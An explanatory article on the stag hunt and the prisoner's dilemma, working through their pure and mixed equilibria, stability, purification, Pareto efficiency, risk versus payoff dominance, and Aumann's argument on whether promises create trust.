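# Equilibria of the stag hunt and the prisoner's dilemma, and which of them are stable

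## What are the two games, and what is an equilibrium?

The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt are two of the simplest models in game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. Each game has two players, who each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. Both do well if both cooperate, and defecting protects a player whose partner defects. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player does better by defecting whatever the partner does, while in the stag hunt, defecting is better only if the partner defects too. Cooperation can therefore fail in the prisoner's dilemma because each player would gain by cheating, and in the stag hunt because neither trusts the other enough.

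### Where the games come from

The stag hunt goes back to a passage in Jean-Jacques Rousseau's *Discourse on Inequality* (1755). Some men set out to catch a deer, and each understands that he must keep to his post. But if a hare runs past within reach of one of them, he goes after it and worries little that his companions lose the deer. This story is not yet a game because, as the philosopher Skyrms points out in *The Stag Hunt* (2001), Rousseau gave no value for a hare or for a share of the deer, and no odds of success if everyone stays put. Skyrms fills the gaps by assuming that a hunter's chance of catching a hare does not depend on what the others do, that nobody can catch a deer alone, and that a deer is worth much more than a hare. David Hume had already described a case with the same structure, in which two men row a boat and either one wastes his effort if the other stops.

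The prisoner's dilemma began as an experiment in early 1950, when Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, researchers at the RAND Corporation, had two colleagues play a game with this structure a hundred times to find out whether people would learn to reach what theorists now call a Nash equilibrium. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), the mathematician Albert Tucker added the story about prisoners to make the game accessible to psychologists at Stanford. *The Work of John Nash in Game Theory* (Kuhn, Harsanyi and colleagues, 1994) reports that Tucker was on leave at Stanford that spring and worked in the psychology department because office space was short. Someone there asked what he was working on and invited him to give a seminar. The name "prisoner's dilemma" first appeared in print in 1957, in a book by Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa.

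In the prisoner's dilemma, the police hold two suspects in separate cells and offer each the same deal. If only one testifies, that suspect gets the best treatment and the silent one gets the worst. If both testify, both get a small concession. If both stay silent, both get off fairly lightly because the police lack hard evidence. Each suspect does better by testifying, whatever the other does, but both do better if both stay silent than if both testify.

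### One payoff table

Both stories fit the same table, which shows one player's payoffs. The games are symmetric, so swapping the roles gives the partner's payoffs.

| | Partner cooperates (hunts stag) | Partner defects (hunts hare) |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate (hunt stag) | R | S |
| Defect (hunt hare) | T | P |

The letters stand for reward, sucker's payoff, temptation and punishment. They suit the prisoners better than the hunters, since T does not tempt anyone in a stag hunt, but using one set of letters makes the games easy to compare. The games differ in how they order the four payoffs:

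- Prisoner's dilemma: T > R > P > S.
- Stag hunt: R > T, P > S and R > P.

Some authors also require T ≥ P in the stag hunt. Skyrms notes that T might be larger because a hare hunter whose partner hunts stag has no competition for the hare. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy leaves the order of T and P open but puts both above S. None of these extra conditions affects which outcomes are equilibria.

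Miękisz (2018), in *Evolutionary game theory and population dynamics*, gives payoffs for both games. In the stag hunt, a stag is worth 10 units, which two hunters share, and a hare is worth 3, so (R, S, T, P) = (5, 0, 3, 3). In the prisoner's dilemma, a suspect's payoff is the number of years in prison he avoids. He avoids three if both suspects stay silent, none if he stays silent while his partner testifies, five if he testifies against a silent partner, and one if both testify, so (R, S, T, P) = (3, 0, 5, 1).

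### Best replies and Nash equilibrium

A best reply is an action that gives a player at least as high a payoff as any alternative, given what the partner does. With the prisoners' payoffs, defecting yields 5 rather than 3 against a cooperator and 1 rather than 0 against a defector, so it is the best reply to both. One action strictly dominates another when it yields a higher payoff whatever the partner does. Defecting therefore strictly dominates cooperating, and a prisoner who sees this can decide to defect without knowing what the partner wants or whether the partner is rational.

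In the stag hunt, hunting stag gives a payoff of 5 if the partner also hunts stag and 0 if the partner hunts hare, while hunting hare gives 3 either way. Neither action dominates, so the sensible choice depends on what the hunter believes the partner will do.

A Nash equilibrium is a choice of strategies, one for each player, in which every strategy is a best reply to the others, so no player gains by deviating alone. The equilibrium is strict if any player who deviates alone does worse. John Nash developed the idea for games in which the players cannot make enforceable agreements. The prisoners could promise each other silence beforehand, but the promise would not change the payoffs. Nash (1951) also noted in *Non-Cooperative Games* that no equilibrium can include a dominated strategy, because the player using it could always do better by switching. Cooperation is dominated in the prisoner's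 dilemma, so it cannot be part of an equilibrium. One of the small examples in the same paper, with payoffs (1, −10, 10, −1), is a prisoner's dilemma, though Nash attached no special importance to it.

### Two margins that determine the equilibria

Finding best replies takes only two comparisons, one for each thing the partner might do. It helps to give each a letter:

- a = R − T is what cooperating gains over defecting against a cooperator.
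- b = P − S is what defecting gains over cooperating against a defector.

In the prisoner's dilemma T exceeds R and P exceeds S, so a < 0 < b. In the stag hunt both margins are positive. Since b is positive either way, the best reply to a defector is to defect in both games, and they part only over how to treat a partner who cooperates. (If both margins are negative, the result is the hawk–dove game, also called chicken, in which each player wants to do the opposite of the other.)

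| | R | S | T | P | a | b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 3 | 0 | 5 | 1 | −2 | 1 |
| Stag hunt | 5 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 |

The margins don't measure how good the equilibria are. Suppose an outsider pays each player 3 whenever the partner defects. S and P, the two entries in the right-hand column of the payoff table, both rise by 3. The player gets this money whichever action she takes, so it gives her no reason to switch, and b stays the same. The prisoner's dilemma becomes (3, 3, 5, 4). Defecting still dominates, but mutual defection now pays 4 against 3 for mutual cooperation, so there is no longer a dilemma. The stag hunt becomes (5, 3, 3, 6), with the same best replies as before, but both hunters now prefer hunting hare together to hunting stag together.

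More generally, adding c to both R and T, and d to both S and P, leaves a and b unchanged but changes R − P by c − d. The signs of a and b therefore distinguish the two games only after we check separately that R > P.

### Mixed strategies and their two readings

Instead of picking one action for certain, a player can use a mixed strategy, which assigns a fixed probability to each action, such as 0.6 to stag and 0.4 to hare. Some games have no equilibrium without mixed strategies. In matching pennies, two players each show a coin. One wins if the faces match and the other wins if they differ, so whatever they show, the loser would have done better to switch. Nash proved that every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one equilibrium when mixed strategies are allowed.

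The payoff of a mixture is its expected value, the average of the possible payoffs weighted by their probabilities, so the size of the payoffs matters as well as their order. Osborne (2004), in *Mixed Strategy Equilibrium*, compares two prisoner's dilemmas, (2, 0, 3, 1) and (3, 0, 4, 1), which rank the four outcomes identically. In the first, mutual cooperation is worth the same as a coin flip between T and P, since half of 3 plus half of 1 is 2. In the second, mutual cooperation is worth 3 and the coin flip is worth 2.5, so the player prefers mutual cooperation.

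Now let x be the probability that the partner cooperates. Cooperating pays xR + (1 − x)S on average, and defecting pays xT + (1 − x)P. Subtracting gives the advantage of cooperating:

xa − (1 − x)b

For the prisoners this is −1 − x, which is negative for every x. For the hunters it is 5x − 3, which is negative if the probability that the partner hunts stag is below 3/5 and positive if it is above 3/5.

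We can read x as the probability that a single partner who randomises will cooperate, or as the fraction of a large population that always cooperates while the rest always defect, with people meeting in random pairs. Osborne treats these readings as equivalent, because either way a player faces a cooperator with probability x.

Both readings are in Nash's dissertation, which Kuhn and colleagues quote at length. On the rationalistic reading, people who know the full structure of the game play it once and work out what to do. On what Nash called the "mass-action" reading, people play repeatedly against changing partners and learn from experience which actions bring higher payoffs. They don't need to know the whole game or be able to reason through it. Nash never published this part of the dissertation, and game theorists largely overlooked it for decades. Biologists studying animal conflict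 arrived at the mass-action reading independently in the 1970s. It was the natural reading for them because natural selection can favour a successful behaviour without the animal calculating anything.

The two readings can differ when the population is small. Take eleven hunters with the stag-hunt payoffs above, so that stag and hare give the same expected payoff when 3/5 of a hunter's possible partners hunt stag. Each hunter has ten possible partners. A stag hunter has no reason to switch only if at least six of them hunt stag, so there must be at least seven stag hunters in all. A hare hunter has no reason to switch only if at most six of them hunt stag, so there can be at most six stag hunters in all. No number meets both conditions, so this population cannot settle into a mixture, even though two players who each hunt stag with probability 3/5 are in equilibrium. *Finite-Population "Mass-Action"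 and Evolutionary Stability* (2011) shows that, in games with two players and two actions, a mixed equilibrium has a finite-population counterpart exactly when it passes a weak test of resistance to mutants. In a very large population the discrepancy is tiny, because one person hardly changes the shares.

### Why an equilibrium need not be stable

An equilibrium is stable, roughly, if small disturbances die out. Suppose a few people switch actions, by mistake or to experiment. If they get lower payoffs than the people who didn't switch, they have a reason to switch back. If they get higher payoffs, others will copy them and the population will move further from the equilibrium. Stability therefore depends on payoffs after some people have switched. The definition of a Nash equilibrium doesn't settle whether it is stable, because it only considers one player switching while everyone else stays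 put.

The mixed equilibrium in the stag hunt is unstable. When 3/5 of a large population hunts stag, both actions give a payoff of 3 and nobody gains by switching. If the share drifts up to 0.65, hunting stag gives 3.25 while hunting hare still gives 3, so more people take up stag and the share rises further. If it drifts down to 0.55, stag gives 2.75 and people abandon it. At the 1994 seminar, Harsanyi gave the general reason to doubt that mixed equilibria are stable, which is that each player has infinitely many other strategies that are equally good replies and so has no incentive to keep to the equilibrium one. But some mixed equilibria are stable in a large population. In the hawk–dove game, when too many people take one action, the other becomes the better choice, and the population moves back toward the mixture.

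Equilibria without mixing can also be unstable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) gives an example in which two players get 2 each if both choose A and 1 each otherwise. Everyone choosing B is an equilibrium because a lone deviator still gets 1. But the deviator also loses nothing, and once two deviators meet, they earn 2 each and A starts to spread. Nash's 1951 paper includes a similar game, and he labelled its worse equilibrium "an example of instability".

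In that example b = 0. In the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt b is positive, so a population of defectors does not have this weakness. If 5% of a population of hare hunters switch to stag, they earn 0.25 on average while the others earn 3. A population of stag hunters is also safe from a small disturbance, because if 5% switch to hare, they earn 3 while the rest earn 4.75. Both outcomes of the stag hunt, the one that pays everyone 5 and the one that pays everyone 3, therefore survive small disturbances. Choosing between them requires further assumptions about how large the disturbances are, whether they keep coming, and how people respond to them.

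## Which pure and mixed equilibria does each game have?

The prisoner's dilemma has one equilibrium and the stag hunt has three. Proving this takes more than checking the four cells of the payoff table, because either player may randomise. Let p be the probability that one player cooperates (or hunts stag), and q the probability that her partner does. With q in place of x, the advantage of cooperating is again qa − (1 − q)b. Compared with defecting for certain, cooperating with probability p therefore gains her

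p × [qa − (1 − q)b]

Her best reply is p = 1 if the bracket is positive, p = 0 if it is negative, and any p if it is zero. The same formula applies to her partner, with p and q swapped.

### The prisoner's dilemma: only mutual defection

In the prisoner's dilemma, a is negative and b is positive, so for every q, neither term in the bracket is above zero and at least one is below it. The bracket is therefore always negative, and the only best reply is p = 0. By the same argument, the partner's only best reply is q = 0. Mutual defection is the only equilibrium, and it is strict because a suspect who stays silent while the partner testifies gets 0 instead of 1.

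The argument covers mixed as well as pure strategies. With the example payoffs the bracket is −(1 + q), so a suspect who stays silent with probability p = 0.1, against a partner who stays silent with probability q = 0.5, gives up 0.15 on average. The loss shrinks with p but disappears only at p = 0.

### The stag hunt: two pure equilibria and a mixture

Start with the four pure outcomes of the stag hunt:

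- Both hunt stag. A hunter who switches to hare loses a = 2, so this is a strict equilibrium.
- Both hunt hare. A hunter who switches to stag loses b = 3, so this is a strict equilibrium too.
- One hunts stag and the other hare, which can happen in two ways. The stag hunter would gain 3 by switching and the hare hunter would gain 2, so neither outcome is an equilibrium. (If both hunters switched at once, they would mismatch again.)

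Next come the mixtures. One hunter cannot mix in equilibrium while the other plays a pure strategy, because the only best reply to certain stag is stag and the only best reply to certain hare is hare. So both must mix. A hunter is willing to mix only if stag and hare pay her the same, since otherwise she would shift all the probability to the better one. Setting the bracket to zero gives qa = (1 − q)b, and therefore

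q = x* = b/(a + b)

The partner's indifference requires p to take the same value. In the example, x* = 3/(2 + 3) = 0.6, which is the break-even point between stag and hare. Neither hunter can gain by deviating alone, so this is an equilibrium, but it isn't strict because deviating alone doesn't lower the hunter's payoff either. The value x* also measures how risky stag is and separates populations that end up hunting stag from those that end up hunting hare.

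For the prisoner's dilemma, the formula gives 1/(−2 + 1) = −1, which is not a probability. Whenever a is negative and b is positive, b/(a + b) is negative, greater than 1 or undefined.

### Two curves that cross three times

A square with q along the bottom and p up the side, both running from 0 to 1, shows the same result. The first hunter's best-reply curve follows the bottom edge (always hare) until q reaches 0.6, rises straight to the top because every p is equally good at that q, and then follows the top edge (always stag). The second hunter's curve has the same shape with the axes swapped, so it climbs the left edge to p = 0.6, crosses to the right edge and climbs to the top. The curves meet at the three equilibria, (0, 0), (0.6, 0.6) and (1, 1). In the prisoner's dilemma, the first player's curve is the whole bottom edge and the second player's is the whole left edge, so they meet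 only at (0, 0), where both defect.

Echenique and Edlin (2004), in *Mixed equilibria are unstable in games of strategic complements*, draw these curves for the Battle of the Sexes, in which two people want to make the same choice but prefer different ones. A player gets 2 if they match on her favourite, 1 if they match on the other option and 0 if they don't match. Here too the curves cross three times, but in the mixed equilibrium each player picks her own favourite two-thirds of the time, so they choose a given option with different probabilities. In the stag hunt's mixed equilibrium, both hunters hunt stag with the same probability only because they have the same payoffs. Echenique and Edlin note that, ties aside, a game with two players and two actions has either a single equilibrium or two pure equilibria and a mixed one.

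### What the mixture pays, and how often it goes wrong

Since stag and hare pay the same at x*, we can read the mixed equilibrium's payoff off either one. Hare pays x*T + (1 − x*)P. Substituting b/(a + b) for x* gives (bT + aP)/(a + b), and writing out the margins in the numerator gives (P − S)T + (R − T)P. The two TP terms cancel, which leaves

v = (RP − ST)/(a + b)

In the example, v = (15 − 0)/5 = 3. A hare hunter in the mixed equilibrium gets T when she meets a stag hunter, which happens with probability x*, and P when she meets another hare hunter, so v = P + x*(T − P). The mixture therefore pays the same as mutual hare when T = P, more when T > P and less when T < P. It always pays less than mutual stag, because a stag hunter in the mixture sometimes gets S instead of R, and S is below R.

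Because the hunters mix independently, they also mismatch often. Both hunt stag with probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 and both hunt hare with probability 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, so they choose differently in the remaining 48% of hunts. In general, the mismatch rate is 2x*(1 − x*), or 2ab/(a + b)², which peaks at 50% when a = b. *Heterogeneous Noise and Stable Miscoordination* (2023) treats frequent miscoordination as the mark of the mixed equilibrium in games of this type. In each mismatch in the example, one hunter gets a hare and the other gets nothing. Each hunter therefore gets nothing in 24% of hunts, although her average payoff is 3, the same as she could have guaranteed by hunting hare.

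### Why a better stag means less stag hunting

If each hunter's share of a stag rises from 5 to 9, stag is worth more, but the hunters choose it less often in the mixed equilibrium, because a rises from 2 to 6 and x* falls from 0.6 to 3/9, or one-third. If the share stays at 5 but a hare is worth 4 instead of 3, the probability of stag rises from 0.6 to 0.8.

| | (R, S, T, P) | x* | Mixed payoff | Mismatches |
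|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running example | (5, 0, 3, 3) | 0.60 | 3 | 48% |
| Bigger stag | (9, 0, 3, 3) | 0.33 | 3 | 44% |
| Bigger hare | (5, 0, 4, 4) | 0.80 | 4 | 32% |
| Hare better when hunted alone | (5, 0, 4, 3) | 0.75 | 3.75 | 37.5% |
| Hare worse when hunted alone | (5, 0, 2, 3) | 0.50 | 2.50 | 50% |

This happens because each hunter's probability of hunting stag has to keep her partner indifferent between stag and hare. Suppose Ann's share of a stag rises to 9 while Ben's stays at 5. If Ben still hunted stag with probability 0.6, Ann would strictly prefer stag and stop mixing, so his probability must fall to one-third to keep her indifferent. Ann's probability stays at 0.6, even though she now has more to gain from a stag, because Ben's payoffs haven't changed.

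The effect also occurs in other games. In the tennis-serve example in *An Answer for the Self-test on Mixed Strategies*, the receiver's equilibrium probability stays at 0.4 after one of the receiver's own payoffs changes to 90. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern had studied what happens when one payoff rises in a two-by-two zero-sum game, and *Comparative statics of mixed-strategy equilibria in noncooperative two-person games* (1984) examines the same question for two-person games in general.

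It is hard to believe that hunters would hunt stag less often after stags got bigger. The definition of equilibrium doesn't explain how they would get from 0.6 to one-third. Right after the change, each of them would prefer stag, and following that preference would take them away from the new mixture. The fall in x* makes more sense as a fall in the confidence a hunter needs in their partner before hunting stag, because a bigger stag is worth trying for even with a less reliable partner.

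### Harsanyi's defence of mixtures

The mixed equilibrium still faces the objection that an indifferent hunter has no reason to choose 0.6 over any other probability. Harsanyi answered in 1973 that nobody has to randomise at all. Payoffs vary a little from person to person, and each player knows only her own. She takes the action that is best for her, and her choice looks random to a partner who cannot see her exact payoffs. Game theorists call this argument purification because it replaces a mixed strategy with pure ones.

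In the stag hunt, for example, suppose a hare is worth 3 + t to a hunter, where t is her private taste, drawn independently for each hunter and uniformly between −0.5 and 0.5. If her partner hunts stag with probability q, hunting stag is worth 5q on average, so she hunts stag whenever t is below 5q − 3. This happens with probability 5q − 2.5, as long as that number lies between 0 and 1. For both hunters to be right about each other, this probability must equal q, which gives q = 0.625. Each hunter then hunts stag if her t is below 0.125 and hare if it is above, without randomizing. She is indifferent only if t is exactly 0.125.

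If tastes range from −h to h instead, the same steps give q = (3 − h)/(5 − 2h), which is about 0.604 when h = 0.1 and approaches 0.6 as h shrinks to zero. The mixed equilibrium is thus the limit of equilibria in which people choose pure strategies based on their own tastes. Harsanyi proved that the same holds for every equilibrium of almost every finite game when the private variations are independent. If the variations are strongly correlated between the players, even small ones can leave the game with a single equilibrium.

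Purification explains why a hunter would keep to her part if she expects her partner to hunt stag 62.5% of the time, but it does not show that the hunters would return to 62.5% if their expectations were slightly off. Suppose everyone in a large population with these tastes replies to the share of stag hunters in the previous round. If that share is 0.635 instead of 0.625, it rises to 5 × 0.635 − 2.5 = 0.675 in the next round, then to 0.875, and then everyone hunts stag. If it starts at 0.615, it falls to 0.575, then 0.375, then zero. Each round multiplies the distance from 0.625 by five until the share reaches zero or one. With tastes between −0.1 and 0.1, each round would multiply it by 25, so the closer the purified equilibrium comes to the original mixture, the faster the population leaves it.

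Echenique and Edlin prove a version of this result for all games in which each player has more reason to choose a higher action when the others do. They assume only that players reply to their current beliefs, and that seeing play at least as high as anything they had thought possible never lowers their expectations. Any given error in beliefs then upsets the purified mixture, provided the private variations are small enough. Their theorem leaves open whether an arbitrarily small error would also upset it when the size of the variations is fixed.

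*Adaptive Play by Idiosyncratic Agents* (Myatt and Wallace, 2002) closes that gap for games like the stag hunt. In its model, one player at a time leaves the population and is replaced by a newcomer with newly drawn payoffs, who sees what the others are doing and picks her best reply. When payoffs vary only a little, there are three equilibria, close to 0, x* and 1, and best replies move the population away from the middle one and toward the outer two. Large variations can leave only one equilibrium, which is stable. For example, with margins of 3 and 2, there are three equilibria when the payoffs have a standard deviation of 1.25 and only one when it is 2.25. But that single equilibrium depends heavily on people's tastes and no longer approximates x*.

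Some mixed equilibria in other games do better, so mixing alone doesn't make an equilibrium unstable. Ellison and Fudenberg, in *Learning Purified Mixed Equilibria*, include purification in a model of learning in a large population, but still have to determine separately which equilibria are stable. So and Ma (2025), in *Learnable Mixed Nash Equilibria are Collectively Rational*, set aside the part of each payoff that a player's own choice cannot affect. They prove that a mixed equilibrium can pass their stability test only if no small joint change would increase what remains of everyone's payoff. In the stag hunt, what remains for each hunter is (a + b)(p − x*)(q − x*). If both hunters move from 0.6 to 0.7, each gains 5 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.05 over staying at 0.6 while the partner moves. They gain the same amount if both move down to 0.5, so the stag hunt's mixed equilibrium fails the test. The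 mixed equilibrium in matching pennies does not fail for this reason, because one player's gain is the other's loss and no joint change can help both.

So and Ma also cite earlier findings that players can be better off if they don't reach a mixed equilibrium. This holds at least weakly in the running example, since the mixed equilibrium gives each hunter 3 and they end up with either 5 or 3 after leaving it. It fails if T is 4, because the mixed equilibrium then gives each hunter 3.75, and moving to mutual hare lowers each payoff by 0.75.

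### When a margin is zero

All of this assumes that neither margin is zero. Suppose first that b = 0 while a stays positive, as would happen if a stag hunter whose partner deserts could always catch a hare on the way home. The payoffs become (5, 3, 3, 3). Then x* = 0, so the mixed equilibrium coincides with mutual hare and only two equilibria remain. Mutual stag is still strict, but mutual hare is only weak, since a hunter who switches to stag alone still gets 3. Stag also weakly dominates hare, meaning that its payoff is never lower and sometimes higher. If there is any chance that the partner hunts stag, stag is the only best reply.

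The reverse holds when a is zero. If the temptation T in the prisoner's dilemma (3, 0, 5, 1) falls from 5 to 3, a player gains nothing by defecting against a cooperator, so mutual cooperation becomes an equilibrium, but a weak one. Since x* = 1, a player is willing to cooperate only if she is certain that her partner will. Mutual defection stays strict. If T falls further, to 2, both margins equal 1 and the game is a stag hunt with x* = 0.5.

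Private tastes eliminate these weak equilibria. In the version with payoffs (5, 3, 3, 3), suppose each hunter has a taste for hare between −0.5 and 0.5, as before. Even if nobody is expected to hunt stag, half the hunters slightly prefer it. Once that half hunts stag, the average payoff from stag is 4, which is more than a hare is worth to anyone, so everyone hunts stag. At a = 0, the same kind of variation eliminates mutual cooperation. This is why Harsanyi's theorem covers almost every game, but not all. If both margins are zero, a player's own action never affects her payoff, and every pair of strategies is an equilibrium.

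## Which equilibrium is best for everyone, and which is safest?

Economists compare outcomes by the Pareto criterion, which avoids weighing one player's gain against another's loss. One outcome is Pareto better than another if at least one player gets more from it and nobody gets less. An outcome is Pareto efficient if no other outcome is Pareto better. In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual silence is Pareto better than mutual defection, since each suspect gets 3 instead of 1. Mutual silence is efficient, and so are the two outcomes in which only one suspect testifies, because any other outcome would give less to the suspect who gets 5. Mutual defection, the game's equilibrium, is therefore the only inefficient outcome of the four.

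In the stag hunt, when both hunters choose stag, each gets 5, which is more than either can get from any other outcome, and this is an equilibrium. Hunters can therefore reach the efficient outcome without a binding agreement, as van Damme and Carlsson point out in *Equilibrium selection in stag hunt games* (1993), but the prisoners would need one to reach theirs.

In 1959, Robert Aumann proposed a stricter equilibrium concept, the strong equilibrium, in which no group of players can deviate together in a way that benefits all its members. Mutual stag is a strong equilibrium, but mutual hare is not, because both hunters would gain by switching to stag together. The prisoner's dilemma has no strong equilibrium, as van Damme (2002) notes in *Strategic equilibrium*. A suspect who stays silent would always gain by defecting, and if both suspects defect, they would gain by switching to silence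 together.

### The condition 2R > T + S

Many definitions of the prisoner's dilemma add the condition 2R > T + S, which means that two cooperators earn more in total than a defector and the cooperator he exploits. The running example meets it, since 6 > 5. If T were 7 instead of 5, the suspects could do better than mutual silence by tossing a coin to decide which of them testifies, for an average of 3.5 each. If they played repeatedly, they could take turns testifying. Without a shared coin, they could still average about 3.08 each if both independently stayed silent with probability 5/6.

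When the condition holds, no outcome has a total payoff above 2R, and neither does any average of outcomes, so no such scheme can give both players more than R. The condition does not affect the equilibrium, because defecting dominates whether T is 5 or 7. The stag hunt always meets the condition, since R is larger than both T and S.

### Payoff dominance and risk dominance

An equilibrium is payoff dominant if it gives every player more than any other equilibrium does. In the stag hunt this is mutual stag, which gives each hunter 5, while mutual hare and the mixed equilibrium both give 3. But this comparison leaves out what happens to a hunter whose partner doesn't play the same equilibrium. A lone stag hunter gets nothing, while a lone hare hunter still gets 3.

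John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten took this danger into account in *A General Theory of Equilibrium Selection in Games* (1988), where they defined risk dominance. In a symmetric game with two actions, the risk-dominant equilibrium is the one whose action is the best reply to an opponent who chooses 50–50. Two other tests give the same answer:

- **A 50–50 partner.** Stag pays (R + S)/2 on average and hare pays (T + P)/2. Stag is better if R + S > T + P, which rearranges to R − T > P − S, or a > b.
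- **Losses from deviating.** A hunter who leaves mutual stag alone loses a, and one who leaves mutual hare alone loses b. Harsanyi and Selten multiplied the two players' losses at each equilibrium and chose the equilibrium with the larger product. This means comparing a² with b², and since both margins are positive, a² > b² exactly when a > b.
- **The break-even probability.** A hunter needs her partner to hunt stag with probability at least x* = b/(a + b) before stag is worthwhile. This is below 1/2 exactly when 2b < a + b, which again means a > b.

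| | (R, S, T, P) | Stag vs hare against 50–50 | a² vs b² | x* | Payoff dominant | Risk dominant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running example | (5, 0, 3, 3) | 2.5 vs 3 | 4 vs 9 | 0.6 | Stag | Hare |
| Hare worth 2 | (5, 0, 2, 2) | 2.5 vs 2 | 9 vs 4 | 0.4 | Stag | Stag |

With these stag payoffs, the two criteria agree if a hare is worth less than 2.5 and conflict if it is worth between 2.5 and 5. (The product test makes sense only if both outcomes are equilibria. In the prisoner's dilemma a² = 4 and b² = 1, but this doesn't make silence risk dominant, because mutual silence isn't an equilibrium.)

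Multiplying the losses matters when the hunters have different payoffs. Suppose again that Ann's share of a stag is worth 9 and Ben's is worth 5, while a hare is worth 3 to both. Against a partner equally likely to hunt stag or hare, Ann would hunt stag and Ben would hunt hare, so the first test doesn't settle which equilibrium is risk dominant. Ann loses 6 by leaving mutual stag and Ben loses 2, for a product of 12. Each loses 3 by leaving mutual hare, for a product of 9, so mutual stag is risk dominant. Adding the losses would also put stag ahead, by 8 to 6, but if we measured Ben's payoffs in units a tenth the size, the sums would become 26 and 33 and put hare ahead. Both products would grow tenfold, so stag would still be risk dominant. Van Damme extends the probability test to this case by adding the two players' break-even probabilities, here 1/3 and 0.6. Stag is risk dominant because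 the sum is below 1.

Harsanyi and Selten also described how players might reason their way to the risk-dominant equilibrium. Each hunter first assumes that her partner already knows which equilibrium they will play, and she assigns probability z to mutual stag. In the running example, she hunts stag if z is above 0.6. Her partner can't observe z and treats every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely, so he expects her to hunt stag with probability 0.4. This is below the 0.6 he needs to hunt stag himself, so he hunts hare. She reasons the same way about him, and both hunt hare. When a hare is worth 2, each expects the other to hunt stag with probability 0.6 but needs only 0.4, so both hunt stag.

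### What risk dominance does not measure

The risk-dominant action can have a lower worst-case payoff than the alternative. When a hare is worth 2, hunting hare guarantees 2 and hunting stag guarantees nothing, yet stag is risk dominant. *Self-Serving Cheap Talk* (Charness 2000) gives a more extreme case, with payoffs (9, 6.9, 8, 7). The action equivalent to hare guarantees 7 and the one equivalent to stag guarantees 6.9. But a = 1 and b = 0.1, so stag is the better choice for a player if there is more than about a 9% chance that her partner will choose it too. Comparing worst cases uses only the lowest payoff from each action, while risk dominance also counts what a player forgoes by choosing hare when her partner hunts stag.

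Hare can have the higher guaranteed payoff even when stag is risk dominant, but if stag has the higher guaranteed payoff, it must also be risk dominant. P is always above S, so stag can have the higher guaranteed payoff only if S > T. Then R − T > R − S > P − S, so a > b.

Risk dominance is also different from risk aversion. The risk comes from uncertainty about the partner, so it affects even a player who cares only about average payoffs, and hare is risk dominant for such a player in the running example. Risk aversion matters if the numbers in the table are amounts of money or meat rather than measures of how much the players value them. Dal Bó, Fréchette and Kim (2020), in *The Determinants of Efficient Behavior in Coordination Games*, note that risk-averse people need more confidence that their partner will choose stag before they choose it themselves. For instance, if a hunter values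 each amount at its square root, the amounts (5, 0, 2, 2) have values of about (2.24, 0, 1.41, 1.41). This raises x* from 0.4 to 0.63 and makes hare risk dominant.

### Should rational players choose stag?

Harsanyi and Selten wanted a theory that picks exactly one equilibrium in every game, using only the game's mathematical structure. They put payoff dominance ahead of risk dominance when the two conflicted, so their theory recommends mutual stag in the running example. One argument for this choice comes from Thomas Schelling's idea of tacit bargaining. If the hunters could talk, they would persuade each other to hunt stag. Both know this, so they can reach the same conclusion without talking.

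Van Damme and Carlsson reply that this comes close to assuming that the players reason as a group, when the theory was meant to explain what individuals would do. In their counterexample, you and a stranger are offered similar bets. If you accept yours, you win $10,000 if the stranger also accepts and lose $90,000 if the stranger declines. Both accepting is the payoff-dominant equilibrium, but accepting is worthwhile only if the stranger is at least 90% likely to accept. They think many people would hesitate even if they could talk to the stranger first.

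Payoff dominance is also awkward because it can depend on payments that no player can influence by her own choice. If an outsider pays each hunter 3 whenever the partner hunts hare, the best replies stay the same but mutual hare becomes payoff dominant. Under a theory that puts payoff dominance first, the recommended choice would then change from stag to hare. Mutual hare is risk dominant with or without the payment. A defender of payoff dominance can answer that a rational pair should care which equilibrium leaves them better off, even if neither hunter can bring it about alone. The disagreement is about whether individual rationality includes that concern.

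### Can a promise to hunt stag help?

Aumann (1990), in *Nash equilibria are not self-enforcing*, challenged the assumption that talking would help. His example is a stag hunt with payoffs (9, 0, 8, 7), so x* = 7/8. A player who plans to hunt stag wants her partner to do the same, because she then gets 9 instead of 0. But a player who plans to hunt hare also wants her partner to hunt stag, because she then gets 8 instead of 7. Both kinds of player have a reason to promise stag, so, in Aumann's words, an agreement to hunt stag "conveys no information about what the players will do".

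The argument depends on T being larger than P, which did not affect which outcomes are equilibria. In the running example both are 3, so a hare hunter gains nothing by misleading her partner. If T rises to 4 because a lone hare hunter faces no competition, misleading her partner does benefit her. If T is below P, she would rather her partner hunted hare too, so she has a reason to be honest.

Charness, who tested Aumann's argument in the laboratory, sets out the main replies. In 1988 Joseph Farrell argued that it is compelling if a player chooses her action before her message, because the message can then only be an attempt to influence her partner. If she sends the message first, her choice of action may depend on whether she expects her partner to believe her. In 1996 Farrell and Matthew Rabin wrote that they saw the force of the argument but suspected that talk would lead to the efficient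 outcome anyway.

Their reasoning distinguishes two properties a message can have, being self-committing and being self-signalling. A promise to hunt stag is self-committing because, if the partner believes it and hunts stag, the speaker does best by keeping it. It isn't self-signalling in Aumann's game, because a player who planned to hunt hare would also want to make it. A promise of silence in the prisoner's dilemma has neither property, since a suspect gains by breaking it even if his partner believes it. Talk is therefore more likely to help in the stag hunt, but only if the players already expect promises to mean something. Charness concludes that Aumann's view and his critics' view are both internally consistent, because the result depends on what players believe about each other's credibility.

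Harsanyi and Selten discussed Aumann's argument in the postscript to their book and conceded that free communication might not be enough to bring about the better equilibrium. Players could count on it only if their idea of rationality already included payoff dominance. Later, in *A new theory of equilibrium selection for games with complete information* (Harsanyi, 1995), Harsanyi measured the strength of each player's incentive to use each strategy, used these measures to estimate a theoretical probability for each equilibrium, and selected the most probable one. He wrote that Aumann's arguments had convinced him to drop payoff dominance and use only risk dominance.

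Aumann's argument shows that a promise may fail to create trust, but hunters who trust each other for some other reason still do best by hunting stag. The argument supports choosing hare only with a further claim about what hunters should believe when they have no reason to trust or distrust each other. Theorists are still trying to reconcile the two criteria. *Stochastic Dominance and Generalized Risk-Dominance for 2×2 Coordination Games* (Lahiri, 2026) broadens risk dominance in a way that removes part of the conflict.

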